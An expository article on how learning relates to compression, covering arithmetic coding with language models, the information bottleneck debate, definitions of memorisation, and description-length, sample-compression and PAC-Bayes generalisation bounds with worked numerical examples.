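# Compression, generalisation and memorisation in classifiers and generative models

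## What does it mean to say that learning is compression?

A machine-learning algorithm takes examples and produces a model, a program whose parameters (adjustable numbers) have been set by training so that it predicts well. A compression algorithm rewrites data in fewer bits so that a second procedure can restore the original. Both succeed only where the data have some regularity. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) attribute the connection to the fact that a pattern that permits prediction makes some outcomes likelier than others, and likely outcomes can have shorter descriptions. Researchers have used the connection to explain generalisation, which means performing about as well on new examples from a source as on the training examples. They have also used it to measure memorisation, the storing of facts about particular training examples.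 Goldberg and colleagues add that the idea has at times served only as "an informal analogy", so its terms need to be defined precisely before anyone can test it.

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. A generative model assigns probabilities to the data themselves, such as whole sentences or images, and can therefore produce new ones. Most language models are autoregressive generative models, which assign a probability to a text by predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training scores a classifier only on its prediction of the label, whereas it scores an autoregressive model on its predictions of every token in the sequence.

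### Bits, probabilities and loss

Suppose a source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses one bit for A, two for B and three each for C and D, an average of 1.75 bits per letter. This average equals the entropy of the source, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a draw when the probabilities are known. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 shows that no lossless code has a lower average.

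Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text or photographs, so a model estimates them. If the model gives an item probability q, the item's code length is −log₂ q bits. A model that wrongly gave each of the four letters a probability of 1/4 would use two bits for every letter, on average a quarter of a bit more than necessary. Cross-entropy is the average code length of data from one distribution under another distribution's probabilities. On fresh draws, its expected value is never less than the entropy, and it equals the entropy only when the model's probabilities are right.

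Cross-entropy is also the loss that training reduces. Training loss is the average code length of the target over the training examples, and test loss is the same average over new examples from the same source. The target is the label for a classifier and the whole sequence for an autoregressive model. The entropy floor holds for test loss but not for training loss, because training has already fitted the model to those particular examples.

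### How a predictor becomes a compressor

The equivalence is constructive, because a method called arithmetic coding turns any predictor that gives probabilities into a lossless compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to large language models. Encoding the word BAD is enough to show how it works.

Suppose the model starts with the four probabilities above. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four stretches of those widths, in alphabetical order, so B gets the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model gives A a probability of 1/2 after B, A gets the lower half of B's stretch, from 0.5 to 0.625. If the model gives D a probability of 1/4 after BA, D gets the top quarter of that half, from 0.59375 to 0.625, because D comes last in the alphabet. This final stretch is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/32 wide, and the five binary digits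 10011 identify it exactly. The code lengths of the three letters, 2, 1 and 2 bits, also add up to five.

The receiver has the same model and the five digits, and knows that three letters are coming. As a binary fraction, 10011 is 0.59375, which lies in B's stretch, so the first letter is B. The receiver runs the model on B, makes the same cuts as the sender, finds A, and repeats the step to find D. A code with two bits per letter would have taken six bits. If the model had given D a probability of 1/2 at the last step, the total would have been four.

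For a sequence of any length, the total is Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) bits, plus an overhead of at most a couple of bits. Developers train language models to minimise this sum. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) therefore notes that compression with a language model depends almost entirely on the quality of its predictions. Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size with the standard program gzip, and to 8.3% with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data, so the second figure may be partly a training loss. When both worked on short chunks of random bytes, their output was slightly larger than the input, because random bytes have no regularity to exploit.

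Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, used dates to separate training loss from test loss. They collected Wikipedia pages, news articles and other material from each month between 2017 and 2023, and compressed each batch with models whose training data ended at different times. On BBC news, LLaMA and its successor Llama-2 did about equally well up to early 2020. After that LLaMA, whose training data came mostly from 2017 to 2020, grew rapidly worse, while Llama-2 held steady until its own cutoff in September 2022. This only approximates a comparison of training and test loss, because the news changes from year to year, so later articles do not come from quite the same distribution, and an article from the training period may not have been in the training data.

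The same accounting works for a classifier, except that only the labels are sent. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagine that Alice and Bob have the same images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If both have the same classifier, the message takes −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits, which is the usual classification loss. For MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, a code that ignores the images takes 60,000 × log₂ 10 bits, or about 199,000. A classifier can shorten the message only by using information the images contain about the labels. The mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures this as the uncertainty about the label Y minus the uncertainty that remains once the image X is known. No classifier can save more than this per label on average.

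### A thousand random strings

A small artificial data set shows the difference in scale. It contains 1,000 strings of 64 bits, with each bit set by a fair coin toss, and each string is labelled with its own first bit. The labels total 1,000 bits and the strings total 64,000.

A classifier that has learned the rule "copy the first bit" gives each correct label a probability of 1, so its loss is zero on the training strings and on all other strings. The mutual information between string and label is one bit, and the other 63 bits of each string are irrelevant to the task. An autoregressive model must predict all 64 bits, and no rule helps. On new strings it can do no better than give every bit a probability of 1/2. A model that does so has a training loss and a test loss of 64 bits per string. By the definition above it generalises perfectly, although its loss equals the entropy of the source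 and it has compressed nothing.

Real text and images lie between these extremes. They have a lot of structure, but they are still high-entropy data, meaning that even after a model has used every regularity, each example takes many more bits to encode.

### Three things that can shrink

In this literature, "compression" can mean compressing the input inside the network, the trained model or the training set. In the example of the thousand strings, the number is different for each.

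The numbers that a layer of a neural network outputs for a given input are that input's representation. If a layer of a classifier passes on only the first bit of a string, the mutual information between the string and its representation falls from 64 bits to 1. The information bottleneck principle concerns compression in this sense. The principle is that a good representation keeps what predicts the target and drops the rest of the input.

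The trained model can also be short. Its description length is the number of bits in a code from which someone could rebuild it. If sender and receiver have agreed that the rule has the form "copy bit number k", six bits can name any of the 64 positions. The sample from which the algorithm found the rule takes 65,000 bits to write out, 65 for each labelled string. Generalisation bounds are theorems that use a short description to derive a guarantee about new data. Engineers also use the term "model compression" for shrinking a network to fit on a phone, but their aim is to save memory, and Blier and Ollivier treat that as a separate problem.

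The third object is the training set, encoded with the model's help. If Bob already has the strings, Alice can send him all 1,000 labels by sending the six bits that name the rule. No scheme can encode the strings themselves in fewer than 64,000 bits on average, provided that the message includes whatever Bob needs to know about the model. When Delétang and colleagues included Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia grew from 8.3% of its original size to about 14,000%. A model that large can reduce the total size only for a far larger body of text.

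These quantities can vary independently. Suppose a classifier is a table of all 1,000 training strings and their labels. It outputs a single bit for each training string, so its representation of the training data is as compressed as the first-bit rule's. But the table takes 65,000 bits to write out, and the classifier can only guess the label of a new string. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, cite a construction of this kind from earlier work, in which a network memorises its training labels and still looks compressed by the classical bottleneck measure.

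Much of the disagreement about compression and generalisation comes from confusing the three kinds of compression. *Requential Coding* (2026) holds that a strong enough compression can guarantee a model's performance on new data. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that the effect of compression varied with the architecture and the data set, and that in some cases the more compressed networks generalised worse. These findings are compatible because the guarantee concerns compression of the trained model's description, while the mixed results concern compression of representations.

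*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) usefully separates two of the senses of compression. A network's parameters represent the training set, while the outputs of its layers represent whatever input arrives next, including inputs that did not exist during training. Proof or experiment is then needed to establish whether compressing one also compresses the other. Yang and colleagues regard it as unclear from the earlier literature whether these are two aspects of one property or separate phenomena with the same name. They prove a partial link by showing that the description length of the parameters limits how far the part of the network that forms the representations can depend on the training set.

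### Two things called memorisation

The term "memorisation" is similarly ambiguous. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, observe that it commonly refers to fitting labels, which they distinguish from storing entire examples.

Label memorisation means fitting the label of a training example that the other examples could not have predicted. As *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) points out, an algorithm has no other way to fit such a label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives the formal definition. Take a learning algorithm A and a training set S, and let h be the model that training produces. The score of example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

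mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i].

An algorithm that finds the first-bit rule scores zero on all 1,000 strings, since it labels each one correctly whether or not that string was in the training set. If the labels are coin tosses instead, an algorithm that fits them all labels every string correctly when that string is in the training set and half of the time when it isn't, so each score is 1/2. Accuracy is 100% on the training strings and 50% on new ones, so the gap is also 1/2. Feldman shows that the average score, in expectation over training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy.

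Example memorisation means storing the content of a training example, including parts irrelevant to the task. Brown and colleagues measure it from the standpoint of an observer who already knows the source P exactly but has not seen the training set X. The observer then receives the trained model M. The drop in the observer's uncertainty about the training set is the sample-specific information,

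I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P).

Conditioning on P removes what the model has learned about the source in general and leaves only its information about these particular examples. For the thousand strings, H(X|P) is 64,000 bits. A complete copy contains all 64,000 bits, while the first-bit rule contains none of them, because training would have produced the same rule from almost any other thousand strings. If the labels are coin tosses, a model that fits every label must contain at least 1,000 bits about its training set, which is still a small fraction of the information in the strings.

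A program can memorise its training examples and still generalise perfectly. Suppose it applies the first-bit rule and also stores a copy of its training strings that it never uses. It labels new strings perfectly and its label memorisation is zero, but its sample-specific information is the full 64,000 bits. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes that people usually think of memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman's result about the gap gives this view some support, but only for the memorisation of labels.

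Neither definition settles what a user could get out of the model. Brown and colleagues caution that their measure does not directly show whether an attacker with limited computing power could recover the stored data. Conversely, a model's ability to produce something in its training data does not prove that it memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a language model that adds two numbers correctly. The sum may well appear somewhere in the training data, but the model could have produced it without having seen the equation.

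## Do classifiers generalise because their layers discard information about the input?

The best-known theory that explains generalisation by compression inside the network is the information bottleneck. Naftali Tishby and co-workers introduced the method in 1999, and Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to neural networks in 2015. Let X be the input, Y its label and Z the representation that some layer computes from X. The best representation is then the one that minimises

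I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number it keeps about the label. One more bit about the label offsets β more bits about the input.

The earlier example used random 64-bit strings, each labelled with its own first bit. With β set to 10, four possible representations of these strings have the following scores (lower is better).

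| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the second bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the first bit | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| the whole string | 64 | 1 | 54 |

One bit is enough to predict the label, and keeping only the first bit is optimal for any β above 1. A copy of the whole string predicts the label equally well but keeps 63 unneeded bits. The quantity I(X;Z|Y), which is the information the representation gives about the input once the label is known, counts these bits.

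The usual argument that discarding the 63 bits helps with new strings is based on the number of possible rules. There are 2^64 strings and therefore 2^(2^64) ways to label them all. A classifier that can use any of these labellings can fit any labels on 1,000 different training strings, even coin tosses, so a good fit is no evidence of a real regularity. A classifier that sees only one bit, which its designer chose in advance, has just four rules: always 0, always 1, copy the bit, or invert it. The chance that one of the four fits 1,000 coin tosses is at most 4 in 2^1000, so if one of them does fit the training labels, it almost certainly reflects a real regularity.

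### Fitting, then compressing

Each layer of a network works only from the output of the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the input than that layer does. This theorem, the data processing inequality, compares layers at different depths. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) makes a separate claim, that a single layer's information about the input first rises and later falls during training.

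Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks to classify the 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, which a fixed rule split about evenly between two labels. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron passed its result through tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and treated outputs in the same bin as identical. They repeated the training 50 times with different starting weights and samples of the strings.

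For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand epochs they lost information about the input, and all 50 networks took similar paths. The training objective did not require this loss. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which uses a small batch of examples to estimate how the weights should change. After about 350 epochs, the average change had become small compared with its variation from batch to batch, so the weights mostly changed at random. They argued that these random changes erase information about the input that is not needed to predict the label. They believed this compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

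One of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results fits this account badly. In networks trained on only 5% of the strings, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed the overfitting largely to compression. They added that the two phases should be verified on larger problems.

### A different activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw both phases. They then replaced tanh with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common choice in practice, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Information about the input now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still generalised well. They saw the same pattern in larger networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a different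 estimation method. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its final classification layer, which used a different function.

A model with a single hidden neuron shows the cause. The neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh, and the output is sorted into 30 bins. When the weight is small, all outputs lie near zero and share a few bins, so the binned output contains little information. A larger weight spreads the outputs over many bins, which raises the information. A very large weight pushes nearly every output close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are used and the information falls to about one bit. In a tanh network whose weights start small and end large, the measured information therefore rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so although half of the inputs give zero, the outputs for the other half spread out further as the weight grows,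 and the measured information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues found every combination of compression and generalisation. The original tanh network compressed and generalised, but when trained on only 30% of the data it compressed and overfitted. The ReLU network generalised without compressing, as did a linear network (one with no activation function). A linear network with as many training examples as inputs overfitted badly and did not compress. Removing the batch-to-batch noise from training, by computing each weight update from the whole training set, had little effect on how much tanh networks compressed.

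A further experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supports the theory. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the target and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the noise inputs grew at first and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no such fall. The network did discard what the task required it to ignore, but it did so while fitting the data, so there was no later phase that could explain its generalisation.

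### What the bins measured

The original pair replied during peer review that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and produced a ReLU network that did show both phases, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen recount in *Information Bottleneck* (2021). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still saw no compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) provided some evidence for the original pair's view. It used bins that adjust to the spread of the neurons' outputs, and found that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression, including in ReLU networks. Lorenzen and colleagues reviewed the field and list six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not and nine with mixed results.

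Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained why the answer could depend so heavily on the bins. A tanh network with no randomness gives different outputs for different inputs, for all but a negligible set of weights. Even a difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to identify the input. With 4,096 equally likely strings, the true mutual information between the input and any tanh layer is therefore log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits before, during and after training, so the 2017 plots cannot have shown it falling. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves rose towards 12 bits and flattened out.

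The plots did reflect a real change in the networks. During training, inputs of the same class move closer together in a layer's output space until many share a bin, and Goldfeld and colleagues identified the falling curves as a measure of this clustering. To test the idea, they built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and sensitive to the weights. With low noise, such a network made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images, the same as its noiseless counterpart. Mutual information fell during training in some of the noisy networks but not in others, and in all of them it followed how tightly the representations clustered.

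Mutual information does not depend on the distances that determine whether points form clusters. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates how misleading a binned estimate can therefore be. If the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most of the data fall into one bin, and the layer appears to contain almost no information about the input or the label, even though the clusters separate the classes perfectly.

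Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by using networks in which each neuron could output only a small number of distinct values, both during and after training. They could therefore count the states of a layer and compute its mutual information exactly. Every layer showed a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in all experiments, but among the hidden layers only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer had so many possible states that they lost no information. These results show that the compression phase in the 2017 experiment was not merely an artefact of binning. They also confirm the main objection to that experiment, since the hidden layers of the ReLU networks did not compress.

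### An encoder that memorises in one bit

The counting argument has another flaw that better measurement would not fix. It assumed that the one bit was chosen in advance, but a network learns its encoder, the part that turns an input into a representation, from the training set. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, describe an encoder that maps each training input to its label. If the two labels are equally common, the representation holds one bit about the training inputs and one bit about their labels. This is the ideal bottleneck score, and the encoder reaches it whatever the labels are.

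Suppose the labels on the thousand strings are coin tosses. This encoder fits all of them but does no better than chance on new strings. Its output is always a single bit, so I(X;Z) is at most one bit on both the training strings and new ones, and even an exact measurement of it would not reveal the failure. Limiting the representation to one bit restricts the classifier's final step to four rules but still allows 2^(2^64) possible encoders. The encoder can therefore fit noise that the final step cannot, and the bottleneck objective does not account for that freedom.

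Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that a low-entropy representation guarantees generalisation when the encoder is independent of the training set, but the guarantee can be very weak. A classifier whose representation has two bits of entropy can need as many as 2^100 training examples to reach an error of 1%. Entropy is an average, so a low-entropy representation may take one value 99% of the time and scatter the remaining 1% over a huge number of rare values. The classifier would have to see each rare value before it could label it.

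Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the theory by charging for the encoder as well. Write φ for the encoder, S for the training set and n for the number of training examples. With high probability, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between test loss and training loss is at most

√[ (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n ].

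I(X;Z|Y) measures the superfluous bits in the representation. The new term, I(φ;S), measures how much the encoder depends on its particular training set. Both are close to zero for the first-bit rule, because the representation is the label and almost any thousand strings would have produced the same encoder. The encoder that fits a thousand coin tosses contains at least 1,000 bits about the training set, so the fraction under the root is at least 1, and the bound is too large to rule out the actual accuracy gap of 1/2.

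The theorem also removes the exponential from an earlier conjecture, which had 2 to the power of I(X;Z) in the numerator. Under the conjecture, 20 bits of information would count as about a million, whereas in the new bound they count as at most 20. The bound holds for whichever layer gives the smallest total. A deeper layer keeps fewer superfluous bits, but its encoder includes more trained weights and so depends more on the training set. Yang and colleagues tied that dependence to description length, which links the repaired bottleneck to the theories that compress the model instead of the input.

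Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the bound's main factor on 540 networks that classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They estimated the terms for each network and compared them with its gap in loss. The superfluous information alone, at the layer where it was smallest, had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap. The whole network's dependence on the training set had a correlation of only 0.29, while the sum of the two terms, again at the best layer, reached 0.85. The sum had a smaller advantage in rank correlation, where it reached 0.86 and the old quantity I(X;Z), averaged over the layers, reached 0.85 without any term for the encoder.

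These correlations are limited evidence for two reasons. First, the networks were deterministic, so Kawaguchi and colleagues had to add noise to the representations for the analysis, and their estimates of I(X;Z|Y) may largely reflect the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues described. Second, in a smaller experiment that held the estimated I(X;Z) roughly constant across 216 networks, the best measure had a correlation of only 0.41 with the gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues say of their theorem that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, "although it is not the only or necessary way". Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, likewise derives a bound with three factors: the information that irreversible layers discard, the largest possible loss, and the remaining uncertainty that connects features and labels.

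### Replies to the objections

Defenders of the bottleneck have answered in three ways: by changing the task, the quantity or the kind of evidence.

The result with 70 noise inputs suggested that a network compresses when some of its input is irrelevant to the task. In the standard 12-bit problem every bit may matter to the rule, whereas the background of a photograph usually does not affect its label. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that even ReLU networks can compress during training if the input has relevant and irrelevant parts. The absence of compression in Saxe's ReLU networks is therefore partly due to the data. This does not show that compression causes generalisation, since a network may discard irrelevant inputs as a result of having learned the right rule.

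In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replaced the standard measure of compression with one based on synergy, the information that several features give together but not separately. For example, if a label records whether two random bits differ, the two bits together determine it, but neither alone gives any information about it. Under the new measure, networks with five different activation functions all showed a compression phase, while the standard measure showed one only for tanh. They also trained image classifiers of eight depths, from 20 to 110 layers, and found that the generalisation gap was smaller in networks whose predictions depended more on the interplay between an image and the random crops and flips applied in training (correlation −0.79).

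That correlation is interesting, but the new compression phase is weaker evidence than it appears. It is a fall in a different quantity, so the layers may not be losing information about the input in the original sense. Westphal and colleagues also still rely on binning, because other estimators would be too slow to run at every epoch. Their theoretical case for synergy assumes at one step that a low I(X;Z) improves generalisation, and cites the bottleneck literature for this, so it cannot independently support that literature.

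The evidence from timing comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on two algebraic tasks. On the first, division modulo 96, training error reached zero after about 5,000 steps, but good performance on new examples took about 100,000. The hidden layer's measured information about the input rose at first, began to fall at about the point where test performance started to improve, and levelled off when test error reached zero. On the second task, multiplying permutations, the information also began to fall when test performance started to improve, but at a later step.

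De Mello Koch and Ghosh take this as a sign that generalisation needs compression, which they see as a kind of forgetting. The timing is striking because the network generalises long after it fits the training data. But compression and generalisation could have a common cause, since a network that replaces a memorised table with an arithmetical rule would be expected to cluster its representations at that moment. An experiment would have to block compression and check whether the network still generalised. Saxe's ReLU and linear networks come closest to such a test, and they generalised without compression.

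### How much of its input a layer loses

Spiridonov and colleagues used a more practical measure than mutual information, namely how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. They studied nine convolutional networks trained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same filters to every small patch of its input. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues collected patches from 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder that maps the layer's output back to the patch. They then computed R² on patches from another 8,000 images. R² is the share of the patches' variance that the reconstruction captures, so a value of 1 means perfect recovery.

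In seven of the nine networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, the first layer's input could be recovered almost perfectly, but the last layer's only with an R² of 0.1 to 0.4. In MobileNetV2, R² fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 at the second-to-last such layer to 0.79 at the last. These values measure recovery of each layer's own input, not the original photograph, so the loss at the last layer adds to any loss in earlier layers.

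Depth predicted recovery less consistently than how much the layer's shape compresses its input. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divided that count by the number of output channels. In all nine networks, the larger this ratio, the lower the recovery. Layers with more output channels than directions had an R² close to 1 at any depth. Much of the information loss therefore comes from the architecture, because making a layer narrow determines before training that it will lose information.

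To find out what training adds, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a layer of the same shape and random weights. If training worked by removing information about the input, one would expect trained layers to be harder to invert than random ones. The difference varied across architectures, and individual properties of the trained weights had opposing effects. Copying the directions to which a trained layer responds onto random weights tended to increase recovery of the input. Copying the relative strengths of those responses lowered it, and so did copying how rarely the trained neurons fire.

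R² gives most weight to the directions in which the patches vary most, and it does not measure information in bits. The figures are also lower bounds on what a layer preserves, because larger decoders recovered more from the narrow layers. But they come from full-sized image classifiers, whereas the two-phase claim was based on networks with a few dozen neurons. They confirm that full-sized classifiers lose a lot of detail before producing a label, and they give no sign that training generally increases this loss.

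Whether a classifier generalises depends only on the labels it gives, and networks that give the same labels can keep very different amounts of information about the input in their hidden layers. Suppose the correct label for a 64-bit string is its first bit. One network keeps only that bit from the first layer onwards, while another carries all 64 bits through every hidden layer and picks out the first at the end. Both have the same test loss, because the loss depends only on the first bit, so a classifier can discard the other 63 but doesn't need to. Saxe and colleagues constructed a family of linear networks that all compute the same function but differ in their mutual information with the input. Discarding information in the hidden layers is therefore not necessary for generalisation, and the encoder that memorises coin tosses shows that it is not sufficient.

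## Does a short description of a classifier guarantee that it generalises?

An encoder can memorise the training set even if the representation it produces holds only a single bit. A guarantee about new data therefore has to limit the whole classifier, and limiting its description length does this. If a classifier has a short description, in a coding scheme chosen before seeing the training data, then its test error (the share of new examples it labels wrongly) is probably not much higher than its training error (the share of training examples it labels wrongly).

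### From code length to test error

Suppose first that someone picks a classifier before seeing any data. Each of the n training examples is then an independent trial of the classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, the classifier's test error exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²).

Training breaks this assumption, because it picks the classifier that happens to fit the sample. The inequality must therefore hold for every classifier that training might have picked. Fix a code in advance in which no codeword is the beginning of another, like the code 0, 10, 110, 111 for four letters. In any such code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is the length in bits, is at most 1. So if each classifier gets a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L), the failure probabilities of all classifiers together come to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L)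 and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the code satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

With 60,000 training examples, a code of 5,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.17, so a classifier that makes no training errors would mislabel at most 17% of new examples. For the thousand random strings labelled with their own first bit, the rule takes six bits to name and the gap is at most 0.06. The table of all the strings and their labels takes 65,000 bits, for which the formula gives a bound of 4.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

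Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bound is easy to compute for a real network. One trains the network with any method, measures its training error, and uses the size of its compressed file as L, with a small correction to make the code prefix-free. The training method does not have to take the code into account or favour short files. If the code compresses the trained network poorly, the bound is looser but still holds.

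L can be too large for the bound to be useful. Even with no training errors, the bound falls below 1 only if L is less than about 2.9 bits per training example. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each and trained on 50,000 images, L is more than 1,000 bits per image.

### Classifiers rebuilt from a few examples

Some classifiers can instead be described by a small subset of their training examples. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the training examples closest to it, the support vectors. Retraining on the support vectors alone gives the same boundary. In 1986, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced sample compression theory, which derives a generalisation guarantee from this property.

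Suppose k of the n training examples are enough to rebuild the classifier. If the k positions are chosen in advance, the other n − k examples are not used to rebuild it, so they are a fair test of it. In practice the algorithm chooses the positions after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every possible choice. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a version of the bound in which a classifier rebuilt from 100 of 60,000 examples has a test error at most 0.08 above its error on the remaining examples, again with δ = 0.05.

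Most of that 0.08 comes from the about 1,060 bits needed to specify the 100 positions. The bound doesn't count the content of the examples, although the classifier may have to store them whole. A classifier can therefore contain complete training images and still have a guarantee that it generalises.

### Many good settings instead of one

A network's weights rarely need to be exact. If a large region of settings works equally well, naming the region takes fewer bits than naming one point in it. PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, makes use of this. It starts from a prior distribution P over classifiers, fixed before training, and lets training choose another distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ,

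average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ].

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P and replaces L ln 2 in the bound. Suppose one in 1,024 settings drawn from P classifies the whole training set correctly, and let Q be P restricted to those settings. The divergence is then ln 1,024, or ten bits, even if a single setting would take millions of bits to write out. With 60,000 training examples, the test error averaged over random draws from Q is at most about 1%. The guarantee applies only to this average, but a developer normally deploys one particular network.

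### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed why a theory of generalisation has to consider the individual trained network. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten classes, then trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% on the test set. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

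Older theories bound the gap by the flexibility of the whole model class, the set of functions that the architecture can express. This set is the same in both experiments, so the bound is the same whether the gap is 14 points or 90. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why it does not help to assume that the training algorithm reaches only a small part of the set. If the reachable part were small, the gap would be small for random labels too. Random labels force the test error to 90%, so the training error would also be high, but Zhang and colleagues found it to be close to zero.

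Description length separates the two networks. Each random ten-class label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits. Running the network that fits these labels on the images recovers the labels, so no code for the network can be much shorter than that. Blier and Ollivier prove this with a counting argument, which shows that there are too few short programs to cover all the possible label sequences. The chance that any code saves more than 21 bits is below one in a million.

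With L = 166,000 and n = 50,000, the square root in the bound is 1.07, so there is no guarantee. A sharper calculation is possible when the training error is zero. A fixed classifier with test error e labels n examples correctly with probability (1 − e)^n. Dividing up δ as before gives

test error ≤ 1 − 2^(−(L + log₂(1/δ))/n),

which for random labels comes to 0.90. That is the error rate of guessing, and it is what Zhang and colleagues measured. For a network that has only memorised its labels, the theory thus promises nothing better than chance.

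The network trained on true labels takes about 53 million bits to store in the ordinary way, so its bound is also vacuous. A short code may exist for this network, though none can for the other, but someone has to find that code before it can give a better bound.

### Bounds for real networks

One way to find a short description is a random low-dimensional search. The algorithm adjusts a few numbers that move all the weights together along random directions, rather than adjusting each weight independently. A shared random seed fixes these directions in advance. Blier and Ollivier cite a 2018 experiment in which 290 such numbers were enough for a small network to classify MNIST digits with about 90% accuracy. At 32 bits each, they take 9,280 bits, and the bound limits the gap to 0.23. A network can thus have far more weights than training examples and still have a short description. On CIFAR-10,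 the same method needed 2,900 numbers, which gives a nearly useless bound of 0.80 on the gap.

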